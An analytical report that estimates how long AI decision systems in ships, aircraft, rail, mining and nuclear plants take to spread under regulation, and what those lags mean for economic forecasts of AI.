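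Industrial robots took even longer to spread. The first was installed in 1961, and by 2021 only 12% of American manufacturing plants had any, according to Goldschlag. Even among plants making transport equipment, the most likely users, the share was 31%. Robots have to meet workplace safety rules, but no authority certifies each design before sale, as aviation regulators do for aircraft. Small plants with short production runs had little use for them.

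Companies worry about reliability even where mistakes are easy to undo. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about AI agents that write and check software. None of the companies let agents work on their own from start to finish, and four used agents for less in production than the agents could do in experiments. The same request could produce different output, and tests could catch errors in code without showing that it did what the engineers intended. A safety-regulated company required two people to review each change.

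The same interviews show how old systems and scarce data together hinder adoption. Models perform poorly on proprietary programming languages and hardware because little about them appears in training data. Companies that can't send confidential designs to a cloud service run smaller, less capable models on their own premises. One company also needed continued access to old versions of a model to reproduce earlier results, and a supplier may not promise that access. The only company with agents working together in production had a single cloud platform and few old systems to connect, unlike a railway with signalling from four decades. The interviewees were mostly at large firms already interested in AI, so typical companies probably face greater difficulties.

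Data came up most often in the research that *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* reviewed. All ten of its representative papers on why organisations adopt AI mentioned data quality or availability. Five mentioned a lack of suitable data governance and regulation, meaning that organisations wanted clearer rules. In heavy industry, models that predict failures need examples to learn from, but these are scarce because well-maintained reactors and aircraft engines rarely fail.

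Workers also resist automation. Dockworkers closed American ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, with automation among the main issues, and their new six-year contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. The ban is a private agreement between unions and employers, but it restricts terminal operators much as a regulation would. Labor shortages can make automation more appealing. Krogness cites a 2021 industry estimate that shipping would lack about 89,000 officers by 2026. That shortage makes it more attractive to owners, and perhaps less threatening to crews, to have one navigator ashore oversee several ships.

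In the Census survey, companies with no plans to use AI most often said it did not apply to their business, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Garcia Luna reports that roughly 20% had safety concerns and a similar share knew too little about what AI can do. In regulated industries, the answer "not applicable" is ambiguous. A ferry company that must keep a full crew by law has no use for software that would replace part of it, and might well choose that answer without thinking of the rule as a barrier.

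### How much of the delay regulation explains

The share of the delay caused by regulation varies greatly with what the system is allowed to do. For advisory systems it is close to zero. Shipowners, airlines and nuclear plants add them when they see a benefit, and the low adoption rates in the surveys reflect cost, data and lack of interest.

Two projects using systems that act under supervision or alone have dates good enough for a rough calculation. Autonomous operation of the Yara Birkeland had slipped by six years as of mid-2026, and approval accounts for at most two and a half of those years, or about 40%. For AutoHaul, the time between the first driverless run and the regulator's decision was less than a tenth of the project's length. Both were first installations by determined companies with a single national regulator. Ships that need agreement from several states would probably lose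 more time to approval, and the calculation leaves out companies that never applied.

In track inspection, by contrast, nearly all of the five-year delay came from waiting for permission. EASA also doesn't yet accept learned systems at aviation's software levels A and B, partly because nobody can produce the necessary evidence, so the missing evidence counts as both a technical delay and a regulatory one. Across supervised systems as a whole, regulation and liability plausibly explain between a tenth and a half of the delay so far. That range is a judgement from a handful of cases, and the upper end would rise if the technology became clearly good enough while the rules stayed the same.

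Even complete records would not give a precise share, because the causes overlap. Suppose the engineering for a new system takes six years, approval takes eight, both start together, and the industry needs another ten years to fit the system to its fleet:

lag = max(engineering, approval) + fitting = max(6, 8) + 10 = 18 years

Approval occupied eight of the 18 years, or 44%. Abolishing it would save only two years, or 11%, because the engineering done in the same period would still take six. If the engineering needed three years, abolishing approval would save five. Speeding up the engineering alone would save nothing in either case. The time lost to approval therefore depends on how fast the engineers would have finished without the wait, which nobody observes. Companies spend less on a system that they don't expect to sell for a decade, so some of what looks like slow engineering is a response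 to slow approval.

The effect of liability is even harder to isolate. Driverless trucks on private mine sites avoid most outside approvals and most of the risk to outsiders, so their success can't show which mattered more. The American track waiver comes closer to separating the two. A railroad is liable for a derailment whether a person or a laser missed the defect. The railroads still wanted to switch to lasers, so for that technology, at least, the obstacle was permission rather than liability.

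## Estimating the lag for AI decision systems

No AI decision system above the advisory level has yet spread through half of any of these industries, so the lag can only be estimated. The simplest way to estimate it is to put dates on the three stages (the rule, the first approval and the spread through the fleet) and see how much they overlap.

### The procedure

1. Name the function and its level of authority, then choose a start date. A good default is the first time the system did the whole job in real conditions. Write down other plausible dates too.
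2. Give each stage a low and a high figure. Start from the dates authorities have published, and set the high figure by how far their earlier dates slipped.
3. Lay the stages on a calendar. Count a stage only for the time when everything else had to wait for it.
4. Add up what is left.
5. Compare the total with earlier technologies, and look for a specific reason if it falls outside their range.

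Step 4 tends to produce wide ranges. If three consecutive stages take 2 to 6, 1 to 5 and 8 to 16 years, the total is 11 to 27 years. If the stages were independent, they would rarely all be unusually short or all unusually long, and a more realistic range would be about 14 to 24 years. But one bad accident or one cautious regulator can slow all three stages, so the wider range is safer.

The last stage follows from the age of the equipment. Half of a fleet has the system after

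T = 0.5 / (u/L + r)

years. L is the working life of a ship or vehicle, u is the share of new ones that come with the system, and r is the share of the whole fleet that owners retrofit each year. The formula assumes a fleet of constant size with evenly spread ages.

### A cargo ship, in full

The function here is supervised navigation, with the navigator on the bridge or ashore. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president at the classification society ABS, describes the industry's attention shifting towards this kind of operation and away from fully unmanned ships.

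The IMO took up the subject in June 2017 and expects its binding code to enter into force on 1 January 2032, about 14 and a half years later. If every ship built from then on has the system, nobody retrofits older ships, and ships last 25 years, then u = 1, r = 0 and L = 25, so T is 12.5 years. Half the fleet would have the system by mid-2044, 27 years after the IMO took up the subject.

Owners can start fitting the system sooner, because the voluntary code took effect in July 2026. If they started then, half the fleet would have the system by early 2039. The first approval adds no time to either estimate, because Japan certified Genbu before the IMO adopted even the voluntary code.

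Retrofits shorten both estimates and partial uptake lengthens them:

| What owners do | Years to half the fleet | Starting July 2026 | Starting January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit every new ship, plus retrofit 2% of the fleet a year | 8.3 | Late 2034 | Spring 2040 |
| Fit every new ship | 12.5 | Early 2039 | Mid-2044 |
| Fit three quarters of new ships | 16.7 | Early 2043 | Autumn 2048 |
| Fit half of new ships | 25 | Mid-2051 | Start of 2057 |
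| Fit fewer than half of new ships | Never | Never | Never |

The rate in the retrofit row is ambitious. *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026) reports the latest figures from the UN trade body UNCTAD, which put the world's merchant fleet at 115,655 ships. Retrofitting 2% of them each year means more than 2,300 ships, while HiNAS Control had passed 500 orders in total by 2026.

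A 25-year working life is the midpoint of the 20 to 30 years that UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) gives for ocean-going ships. A fleet that turned over evenly every 25 years would have an average age of 12.5 years, close to the actual average of 13.3 when ships are weighted by cargo capacity. But the average is 22.4 years when every ship counts equally, and 42% of ships are over 20 years old. An evenly aged fleet with an average age of 22.4 would have ships lasting about 45 years, which would push the half-way date from mid-2044 to 2054. The 25-year figure therefore works for half the world's cargo capacity but is too optimistic for half its ships. Many of the oldest vessels are small, and some fall below the code's threshold of 500 gross tons.

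Turnover has also slowed. Owners scrapped only 0.25% of the fleet in 2024, while capacity grew by 3.4%. New ships therefore added about 3.65% of the fleet, close to the 4% in the simple model, but hardly any old ships left to make room. If d is the yearly addition of new ships and g the growth of the fleet, the share with the system after t years is

(d/g)(1 − e^(−gt))

With d = 0.0365 and g = 0.034, the share reaches half after about 18 years, which would be around 2050 counting from the binding code.

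This slow scrapping may not last. MarineLink's *Ship Breaking* (2026) quotes BIMCO's estimate that another 856 dry bulk ships would have been scrapped by now if owners had followed the 2000 to 2019 pattern. Strong freight rates kept the old ships profitable. BIMCO expects dry bulk scrapping in 2028 to be about three times what it was in the first ten months of 2026. The container fleet will be renewed faster, with ships on order equal to 36% of the existing fleet, against 14% for dry bulk.

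The start date also affects the estimated lag, though not when ships get the system. The IMO began work in June 2017, before the technology was usable. The lag to mid-2044 is 22 and a half years if counted from Japan's demonstrations in January 2022, or 18 and a half years if counted from Genbu's first regular service in January 2026.

January 2022 is the start date that best fits the definition of an adoption lag. Counting from then, the lag is 13 years in the fast case, where the code is voluntary and existing ships are retrofitted. It is 31 years in the slow case, where the code becomes binding in 2036, as some delegations suggested, and three quarters of new ships are fitted with the systems. Most of this range is above the median of 14 years for the eight earlier safety technologies that finished spreading. A longer lag is plausible because the MASS Code, unlike the rules behind most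 of those technologies, does not require anyone to buy anything.

### A runway camera and a mine truck

One aviation example is a system that uses a camera to draw a box around the runway while the pilot decides what to do. Its lag can be measured from EASA's first AI roadmap, published in 2020, which is the nearest equivalent to the IMO's 2017 decision. The Air Current reported that the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* came out more than four years later, so measuring from that date instead would make the lag more than four years shorter for the same aircraft.

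The standard, ED-324, is still a draft, but special conditions let a first project proceed before it is finished. This estimate assumes the first approval comes between 2029 and 2033. If authorities then order the camera onto existing aircraft, half the fleet might have it in five years, the time between the rule and the deadline for enhanced ground-proximity warning. If only new aircraft get it and aircraft last 25 years, reaching half the fleet takes 12.5 years. Half the fleet would have it between 2034 and mid-2045, a lag of 14 to 26 years.

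A camera system that lands the aircraft while pilots monitor it would take longer. Suppose an independent monitor brings the requirement down to level B, and authorities accept failure-free service with the advisory version as evidence. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need just over eight years to log the 30 million hours. That puts the half-way date no earlier than about 2042. If the slow case includes four more years for review, the lag is 22 to 38 years.

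Mine trucks are different because operators had no specific rule to wait for. Codelco's driverless trucks entered service in 2008, and almost all the lag since then has been the time the technology takes to spread. These estimates assume a round 50,000 large mining trucks worldwide. A logistic curve through the driverless truck counts for July 2024 and July 2025 reaches half of that total in mid-2029, a lag of 21 years. A curve from the 2025 count through Mining Technology's forecast of nearly 5,000 at the end of 2030 reaches half around 2072, a lag of 64 years. The forecast is probably too low, since it implies that the industry will add fewer trucks in five and a half years than it added in the year to July 2025. But one year of strong growth is weak evidence for the faster curve.

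### Technologies that have not finished spreading

A lag is right-censored when observation stops before the lag ends. European train control has been spreading for 24 years, so its lag is at least 24 years. Leaving out such cases makes the estimated lag too short, because slow technologies are more likely to still be spreading.

Suppose that every year from 2000, one technology that takes 10 years to spread starts spreading, along with one that takes 30. By the end of 2026, only 10-year technologies have finished, so the average among completed cases is 10 years, although the true average is 20.

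The earlier safety technologies show the same bias. Eight finished, in 6, 6, 9, 12, 16, 19, 20 and 23 years (taking the low figure for American train control), an average of about 14. Three had not finished: European train control at 24 years, the single night watch at 35 and digital reactor protection at 36. A simple correction is to divide the total years of waiting for all eleven technologies by the number that finished. This gives 206 / 8, or about 26 years, nearly double the uncorrected average.

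The correction crudely assumes the same chance of finishing every year. The Kaplan–Meier method, standard in medical trials, avoids that assumption. It starts with all 11 cases and, each time one finishes, cuts the share still waiting by the fraction of current cases that finished. The share is 9/11 after six years, 6/11 after 16 and 5/11 after 19, so the median lag is 19 years. The method can also include young technologies. HiNAS Control, three years into its spread, counts as waiting for three years and is then removed, so it isn't treated as having finished in three years and doesn't raise the estimate.

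After 23 years, the share still waiting stays at 3/11. No statistical method can determine from these data whether those three are slow or will never finish.

### Can AI speed up its own approval?

The estimates so far assume that people do the approval work at their usual speed. AI could make it faster by producing safety evidence, helping regulators review it, and making waiting so expensive that everyone hurries. If it did all of these well, past lags would be a poor guide to future ones.

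The best evidence comes from nuclear licensing, where American officials want faster decisions and have tried using AI for the paperwork. The US Department of Energy (2026) reported in March that a tool from the company Everstar had turned a reactor's safety analysis into a 208-page licensing document in one day, which normally takes a team four to six weeks. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an expert judged the result to be about what one would expect of a first version. The tool also had trouble telling a parameter's safety limits from its normal operating range.

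The document was one chapter of an application. Savings over a whole application would be larger, but a company can already have several teams work on different chapters at once.

Licensing reviews have become faster too, though AI doesn't seem to be the main reason. *Licensing Efficiencies*, a page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compares planned and actual times for six completed reviews. Together they took 99 months, 19% less than the 122 planned. The review for TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming took 18 months instead of 27. The agency set the plans itself, so padded schedules may explain some of the gain. It also had new deadlines under a presidential order and reused earlier analyses. As of December 2025, it was only piloting AI for this work.

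By June 2026, an NRC official was crediting AI with shorter licensing reviews, according to *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* (Nakanishi) describes how the agency uses AI when a plant asks to raise its output, which requires a review of about 120 technical areas. The agency's tool summarises the application, checks it for missing parts and compares it with precedents, and staff make the judgements.

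Some projected savings are much larger. Dave, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, analysed more than 1,200 documents from reviews of advanced reactors and found that 95% of exchanges between regulator and applicant raised no blocking issue. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, projects that AI agents handling those exchanges could cut a review from seven years and $500 million to 15 months and $28 million. The baseline for this projection is one design from around 2020. The other 5% of exchanges may also account for most of the elapsed time, because blocking issues send engineers back to the laboratory.

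Elsewhere the use of AI is newer or riskier:

- **Aircraft certification** still relied heavily on manual work in 2025, according to Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification*. Their own tool for searching the rules is an early prototype.
- **Drone waivers** are further along. A June 2025 order in the Federal Register (2025) gave the FAA 120 days to start using AI in its reviews. Evans, in *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*, a trade commentary, points out that applicants use it too. If both sides rely on similar models, the reviewer may miss the same things as the applicant.
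- **Rule-writing** may come next. ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation plans to draft safety rules with Google's Gemini, going from idea to complete draft in 30 days. Some staff called this irresponsible, since an error in such a rule could kill people.

Drafting rules rarely causes long delays, however. It accounted for about 15 months of the twelve years that American train control took. The IMO is waiting for experience with its voluntary code before it adopts a binding one, and better drafting software won't provide that experience.

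The main reply to the objection is that computers can speed up paperwork but not the accumulation of accident-free operating hours, which come from real machines in real weather. A simulator adds evidence only to the extent that it matches reality, and checking the match also requires real operation.

The reply is strong but not conclusive, because many machines can collect hours at once. Suppose 500 crewed ships each ran a navigation system in the background for 6,000 hours a year and recorded what it would have done. If they found no failures in those three million hours, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about one in a million hours. The system couldn't cause an accident during the test because it would control nothing, but the test also couldn't show how other ships would respond to its manoeuvres. AI might also find ways to prove the safety of much larger neural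 networks than today's methods can handle, which would reduce the need for test hours and shorten the lag more than any amount of faster drafting.

Regulators can also let applicants reuse existing test data. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors rely on data from government demonstration reactors, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). Applicants must still explain how their design and site differ. The agency had proposed the rule only in April, so a regulator under political pressure can move quickly without new technology.

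In the ship example, if AI halved the time left before the binding code, from five years to two and a half, half the fleet would have the system at the start of 2042 instead of mid-2044, because fleet replacement would still take 12.5 years. If the code still took five years, but the system became so profitable that owners also retrofitted 2% of the fleet a year, the date would be more than four years earlier than mid-2044. Higher profits from adoption, which make waiting more costly, would therefore shorten the lag more than finishing the code sooner.

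### Ranges by industry and level of authority

Europe's common standard for automatic driving on main lines relies on the European Train Control System (ETCS). Half of the core network will have ETCS in 2030 if governments keep to their plans, or in about 2067 if they continue at their average pace since 2002. The lag for supervised driving is therefore 13 to 50 years, counting from Thameslink's first self-driving trains in 2018. The trains must also be fitted with ETCS equipment.

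Advisory AI tools have spread quickly through American nuclear plants. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum* as saying that nearly all 94 reactors were offered AI this year and most accepted. That was about two years after Diablo Canyon began installing its document search tool, though plants that accepted AI may not rely on it. For AI systems that act on the reactor, the closest precedent is digital protection systems, which have reached less than half of the American fleet after 36 years.

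The ranges below are this report's estimates, not published forecasts. "Perhaps never" marks uses that a current rule or a missing technology prevents altogether.

| System | Counting from | Years until half the industry uses it | Input that moves the estimate most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five industries, advisory, no new approval needed | First sale | 2–14 | Whether owners see a saving |
| Aircraft, advisory (runway camera) | 2020 | 14–26 | Whether authorities order retrofits |
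| Aircraft, supervised (camera landing) | 2020 | 22–38 | How many aircraft log hours with the advisory version |
| Aircraft, unattended | 2020 | Over 22, perhaps never | The two-pilot rule |
| Ships, supervised navigation | 2022 | 13–31 | Share of owners who buy it |
| Ships, unattended navigation | 2022 | Over 18, perhaps never | The rule that a person must be able to take over |
| European main-line rail, supervised | 2018 | 13–50 | Pace of ETCS installation |
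| European main-line rail, unattended | 2018 | Over 13, perhaps never | Approval of obstacle detection |
| Mine trucks, supervised or unattended | 2008 | 21–64 | Whether the growth of 2024–25 continues |
| Nuclear plants, supervised or unattended control | Not yet usable | Over 36, perhaps never | Whether utilities build new reactors or keep repairing old ones |

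## What the lag does to forecasts of economic impact

Forecasts of AI's economic impact usually look five or ten years ahead, and a few run to 2040. If supervised navigation takes 13 to 31 years to reach half the world's ships, much of its benefit will come after most of these forecasts end. Whether this matters to the total impact depends on how much of the economy the slow industries make up and whether the rest of the economy can grow without them.

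### From one task to the whole economy

Most forecasters build the total up from tasks. For each sector they estimate four numbers and multiply them, then add up the results:

gain by year T = sum over all sectors of s × e × c × a(T)

Here s is the sector's share of national output, e is the share of its work that AI could do, c is the cost saving on that work, and a(T) is the share of that work for which firms have adopted AI by year T.

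Suppose a sector produces 10% of output, and AI could do a fifth of its work at 25% lower cost. Full adoption would then cut the sector's costs by 5%.

| Adoption by the forecast date | Gain in national output |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% × 5% × 100% = 0.5% |
| 80% | 10% × 5% × 80% = 0.4% |
| 20% | 10% × 5% × 20% = 0.1% |

The multiplication relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In a competitive economy, a small saving in one sector raises total output by the saving times the sector's share, because the knock-on effects on prices and jobs are too small to matter. The theorem fails for large savings because those effects become significant.

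The adoption lag determines a(T), the share of firms that have adopted AI by year T. On an S-shaped curve with a steepness of 0.25 a year, a sector that takes four and a half years to reach half its firms has reached 80% of them after ten years, while a sector that takes 15 and a half years has reached 20%. The extra 11 years of lag therefore cut the ten-year gain from 0.4% to 0.1%.

The slower sector also loses some output every year until it catches up. Shifting the whole curve by 11 years loses 11 times the full 0.5%, or about 5.5% of one year's output in total. Once both sectors have finished adopting, the economy is as rich as it would have been without the delay. The delay therefore makes the gain much smaller in a ten-year forecast but hardly changes it in a forty-year forecast.

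Using one adoption rate for a whole sector can produce large forecasting errors. Suppose route advice saves shipping companies 1% of their costs and 80% of them use it, while moving navigators ashore would save another 4% but only 10% have permission. The sector saves 0.8% + 0.4% = 1.2% of its costs. A forecaster who sees a survey showing that 80% of shipping companies use AI and applies that rate to the full 5% would estimate savings of 4%, more than three times the actual figure.

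### How the leading forecasts treat adoption

The best-known cautious estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who applied Hulten's theorem to the United States in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimated that AI could do 19.9% of the country's work, weighted by wages, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of that work. It would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%, or about 14.4% of their total costs, since labour makes up roughly 53.5% of the total. Multiplying 19.9%, 23% and 14.4% gives a 0.66% gain over ten years in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. After lowering the savings on tasks that are hard for AI to learn, Acemoglu put the gain below 0.53%.

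The 23% comes from a study of computer vision. It is the share of suitable tasks for which a firm would save money by building and running its own system, with no estimate of when firms would do so. The calculation assumes that all these firms will adopt AI within the decade without needing anyone's permission.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) applied the same method to 31 European countries over five years. They tested several possible causes of AI adoption, including bank lending rates, energy prices and education, and found that only wages had a robust effect. Because European wages are lower than American ones, they lowered the average adoption rate to 18%, with national rates from about 8% in Bulgaria to 29% in Switzerland. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.1%, with about 2% in Luxembourg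 and less than a quarter of that in Romania.

The IMF's result depends heavily on who pays to develop the AI. If specialised suppliers built it and rented it to many similar firms, the European adoption rate would be about 75% and the gain about four times as large. Shipping companies already buy navigation software this way, since one type-approved product can be installed on hundreds of ships. For AI that replaces a navigator, approval is harder to obtain than the software, and neither version of the IMF calculation accounts for approval.

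The OECD has produced higher estimates for the G7 economies. It extended Acemoglu's method to include the effects of sectors on one another, and inferred each country's adoption rate partly from an index of its readiness for AI. For the United States and Britain, which specialise in finance and information services, it estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years, or 4% to 14% when compounded. The upper figure assumes high adoption. The estimated gains for several other G7 countries were up to 50% smaller. Labour productivity usually rises more than total factor productivity because firms also invest in more equipment, but that explains only a small part of the gap between these estimates and Acemoglu's 0.66%.

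The main new forecasts of 2026 come from *Past Automation and Future A.I*, by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They studied how automation has raised productivity in several American sectors since the 1950s and found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. A sector waiting for approval therefore forgoes a larger saving each year.

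Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti expect AI to make output about 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion in growth perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, AI makes everything improve as fast as computer chips, and the economy is growing by 13% a year by 2040. Forecasts from the same model therefore vary widely with the assumed speed of automation.

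| Forecast | Gain from AI | How adoption enters | Are regulated sectors separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | 0.66% over ten years | 23% of suitable tasks in every sector | No |
| Misch and colleagues, Europe | 1.1% over five years | 18% on average, higher where wages are higher | Only in a side calculation |
| OECD, G7 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the US and Britain | Differs by country and scenario | Sectors differ, but none waits for approval |
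| Jones and Tonetti, United States | About 4% by 2040 | The model determines when each task becomes automated | No |

None of these forecasts gives ships, aircraft or reactors a later adoption date because an authority has to approve the technology first.

### The IMF's estimate of what regulation costs

Misch and colleagues come closest, with a side calculation of how far regulation would reduce Europe's gain. They looked at national licensing rules for occupations, the EU AI Act and privacy law. For every task, occupation or sector that one of these affects, they halved the share of work that AI could do. Licensing rules and the AI Act each reduced the gain by about 15%, and privacy law by 10%. Together they reduced it by well over 30%, from 1.1% to about 0.7%.

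The halving is an assumption, chosen as a middle ground between regulation having no effect and blocking AI entirely. The method only multiplies, so the estimated loss is proportional to the assumed cut. If halving AI's role in licensed occupations reduces the gain by 15%, those occupations must account for 30% of it. A complete block would then reduce the gain by 30%, and a cut of one tenth would reduce it by 3%. The calculation estimates how much of the economy these rules touch, but it provides no evidence of how strongly they deter AI use.

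The analysis by Misch and colleagues covers little of what slows ships and aircraft. Its licensing data record which people need a qualification, not which machines need a certificate. As Misch and colleagues point out, the data don't list airline pilots as regulated in every country. The privacy calculation covers information services, finance and health. For the AI Act, the team assumed that companies were already complying, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, and the sector rules for ships, aircraft and trains are still pending.

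A permanent limit on what AI can do looks the same as a delay over five years, but the difference matters over 25. A two-pilot rule that never changes removes the saving, while a certificate that arrives in 2040 only postpones it. A forecaster looking that far ahead would have to decide which kind of rule each sector faces.

In their November 2025 follow-up, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, Misch, Park and colleagues kept the 1.1% figure and argued that larger gains depend on a deeper single market and on regulation that adjusts over time. Europe's train control system, which still needs separate approvals in different countries, illustrates both points.

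### When slow sectors hold back the rest

Forecasts that weight each sector's gains by its share of output make slow sectors look unimportant. In these forecasts, a sector with 2% of output can add only a small gain, and a delay there can cause only a small loss. According to the bottleneck argument, this method becomes inaccurate once other sectors have grown a great deal, because people want goods in combination. A factory that designs products ten times faster, for example, still needs ships to bring the steel.

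Suppose an economy has a fast sector with 90% of output and a slow one with 10%, and buyers don't easily replace one sector's products with the other's. A standard formula for this case is

total = 1 / (0.9/x + 0.1/y)

where x and y are the number of times that the fast and slow sectors have multiplied their output. Economists describe this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.5: if one sector's products become 10% dearer relative to the other's, buyers use only about 5% less of them relative to the other's. The table keeps y at 1, so the slow sector doesn't grow at all.

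| Fast sector's output | Total by adding up shares | Total with the bottleneck | Total if both sectors grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.05 | 1.045 | 1.045 | 1.05 |
| × 2 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 2 |
| × 10 | 9.10 | 5.26 | 10 |
| × 100 | 90.1 | 9.17 | 100 |

For a 5% improvement, the bottleneck makes no visible difference, which is why Acemoglu's method can ignore it. When the fast sector's productivity doubles, the economy loses 18% of the possible gain because of the slow sector, nearly twice that sector's share of output. When the fast sector's productivity grows tenfold, the loss is more than half. Total output can never exceed ten times its original level, however productive the fast sector becomes.

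Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that each person now has about 100 million times as many transistors on their desk as in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. In slides from Stanford (2026), Jones argues that unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software makes up 2% of American output and everything else would still take as long as before.

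The example above is too pessimistic in one respect, because it doesn't let workers move to the slow sector when the fast sector needs fewer people. Allowing that in the same model raises the tenfold row from 5.26 to about 6.8, and the hundredfold row from 9.17 to about 28. A rule that requires two pilots makes flying more expensive, but an airline can still add flights by training more pilots. So slow approval of AI would make transport more expensive without stopping its growth.

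Critics of Jones and Tonetti accept that bottlenecks exist but dispute how long they last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than double their fastest scenario, mostly because it forecasts earlier automation. Economic theory doesn't settle the question. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one model in which growth stays bounded by the sectors that are hard to improve, and another in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. That condition is hardest to meet in industries where technology needs approval before use, because the engineering can be finished years before anyone is allowed to use it.

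*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human oversight as the last bottleneck. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that people spend on it would limit growth. In shipping, the MASS Code already requires that a person always be able to take over. If one navigator can safely watch five ships, the owner saves at most 80% of the navigators' time, however good the software becomes. Raising that limit takes evidence that one navigator can safely watch more ships.

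### The dispute over "normal technology"

The best-known argument for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors had barely affected productivity statistics. The gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines and retrained their workers.

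The essay's argument about serious mistakes also applies outside regulation. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours because losing a game does no harm. Driverless cars improve in a similar loop, as better software allows more driving and that driving yields better data. That loop took more than two decades because developers could expand driving in each round only as far as was safe. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, concludes that on this view each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous one is in wide use.

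The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superhuman ability within a few years, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to buy an approved diagnostic program, but many doctors and legal professionals have started using AI without waiting for their institutions. In one study, 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

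The group also rejects the lesson from driverless cars. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on driverless cars reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, which should improve. Its scenario depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and use their own models immediately. The group concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms have to build robots or refit factories, but doesn't think they are insurmountable.

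Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that releasing a product is different from people changing how they work. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. About 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The other survey's figure of 76% is higher largely because it counted something different, as with the surveys of businesses. Both figures are also old by now, and neither side can use them to settle how fast AI is spreading.

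For ships and aircraft, the argument about aggressive users holds only at the advisory level. A ship's officer can ask a chatbot about a weather forecast without telling anyone, but cannot secretly let software run the bridge. Above that level, the aggressive party would have to be a company that controls its own site, as Rio Tinto does, or a flag state that approves ships early to attract owners. That state would still need ports and insurers to cooperate. Such a party is hardly possible in aviation, because an aircraft maker needs approval from both the American and the European authorities.

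The comparison with teenage drivers leaves out the difference between learning a skill and proving it. Authorities license a person after a short test because they know from long experience how people fail, and because one driver's carelessness doesn't make every other driver careless at once. But a flaw in a navigation network is present on every ship that carries it. AI that learned from far less data would take less time to engineer, but authorities would still need millions of failure-free hours, or some other proof, before accepting it for a dangerous function.

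The two sides are closer on heavy industry than their titles suggest, since both expect it to adopt AI slowly. They disagree about whether the delay matters. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and expects the results to overcome most obstacles elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles lie mostly outside the technology and that no improvement in its design will remove them. They cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They acknowledge that their thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

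### Forecasts that were too low

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too low, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

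| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
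| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

The last row is closest to economic impact, and the forecasters were right about it. This result fits a lag between AI's capabilities and its economic effects. It also fits the view that the effects are about to arrive, so it doesn't show whether Narayanan and Kapoor or their critics are right.

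Todd's list covers the abilities of AI models, which companies can test in an afternoon, and sales of software that customers can start using the same day. It includes nothing about ships, aircraft, trains or reactors. Forecasts of approval have missed in the opposite direction, by being too early. The dates for aviation's machine-learning standard and the IMO's binding code have both slipped.

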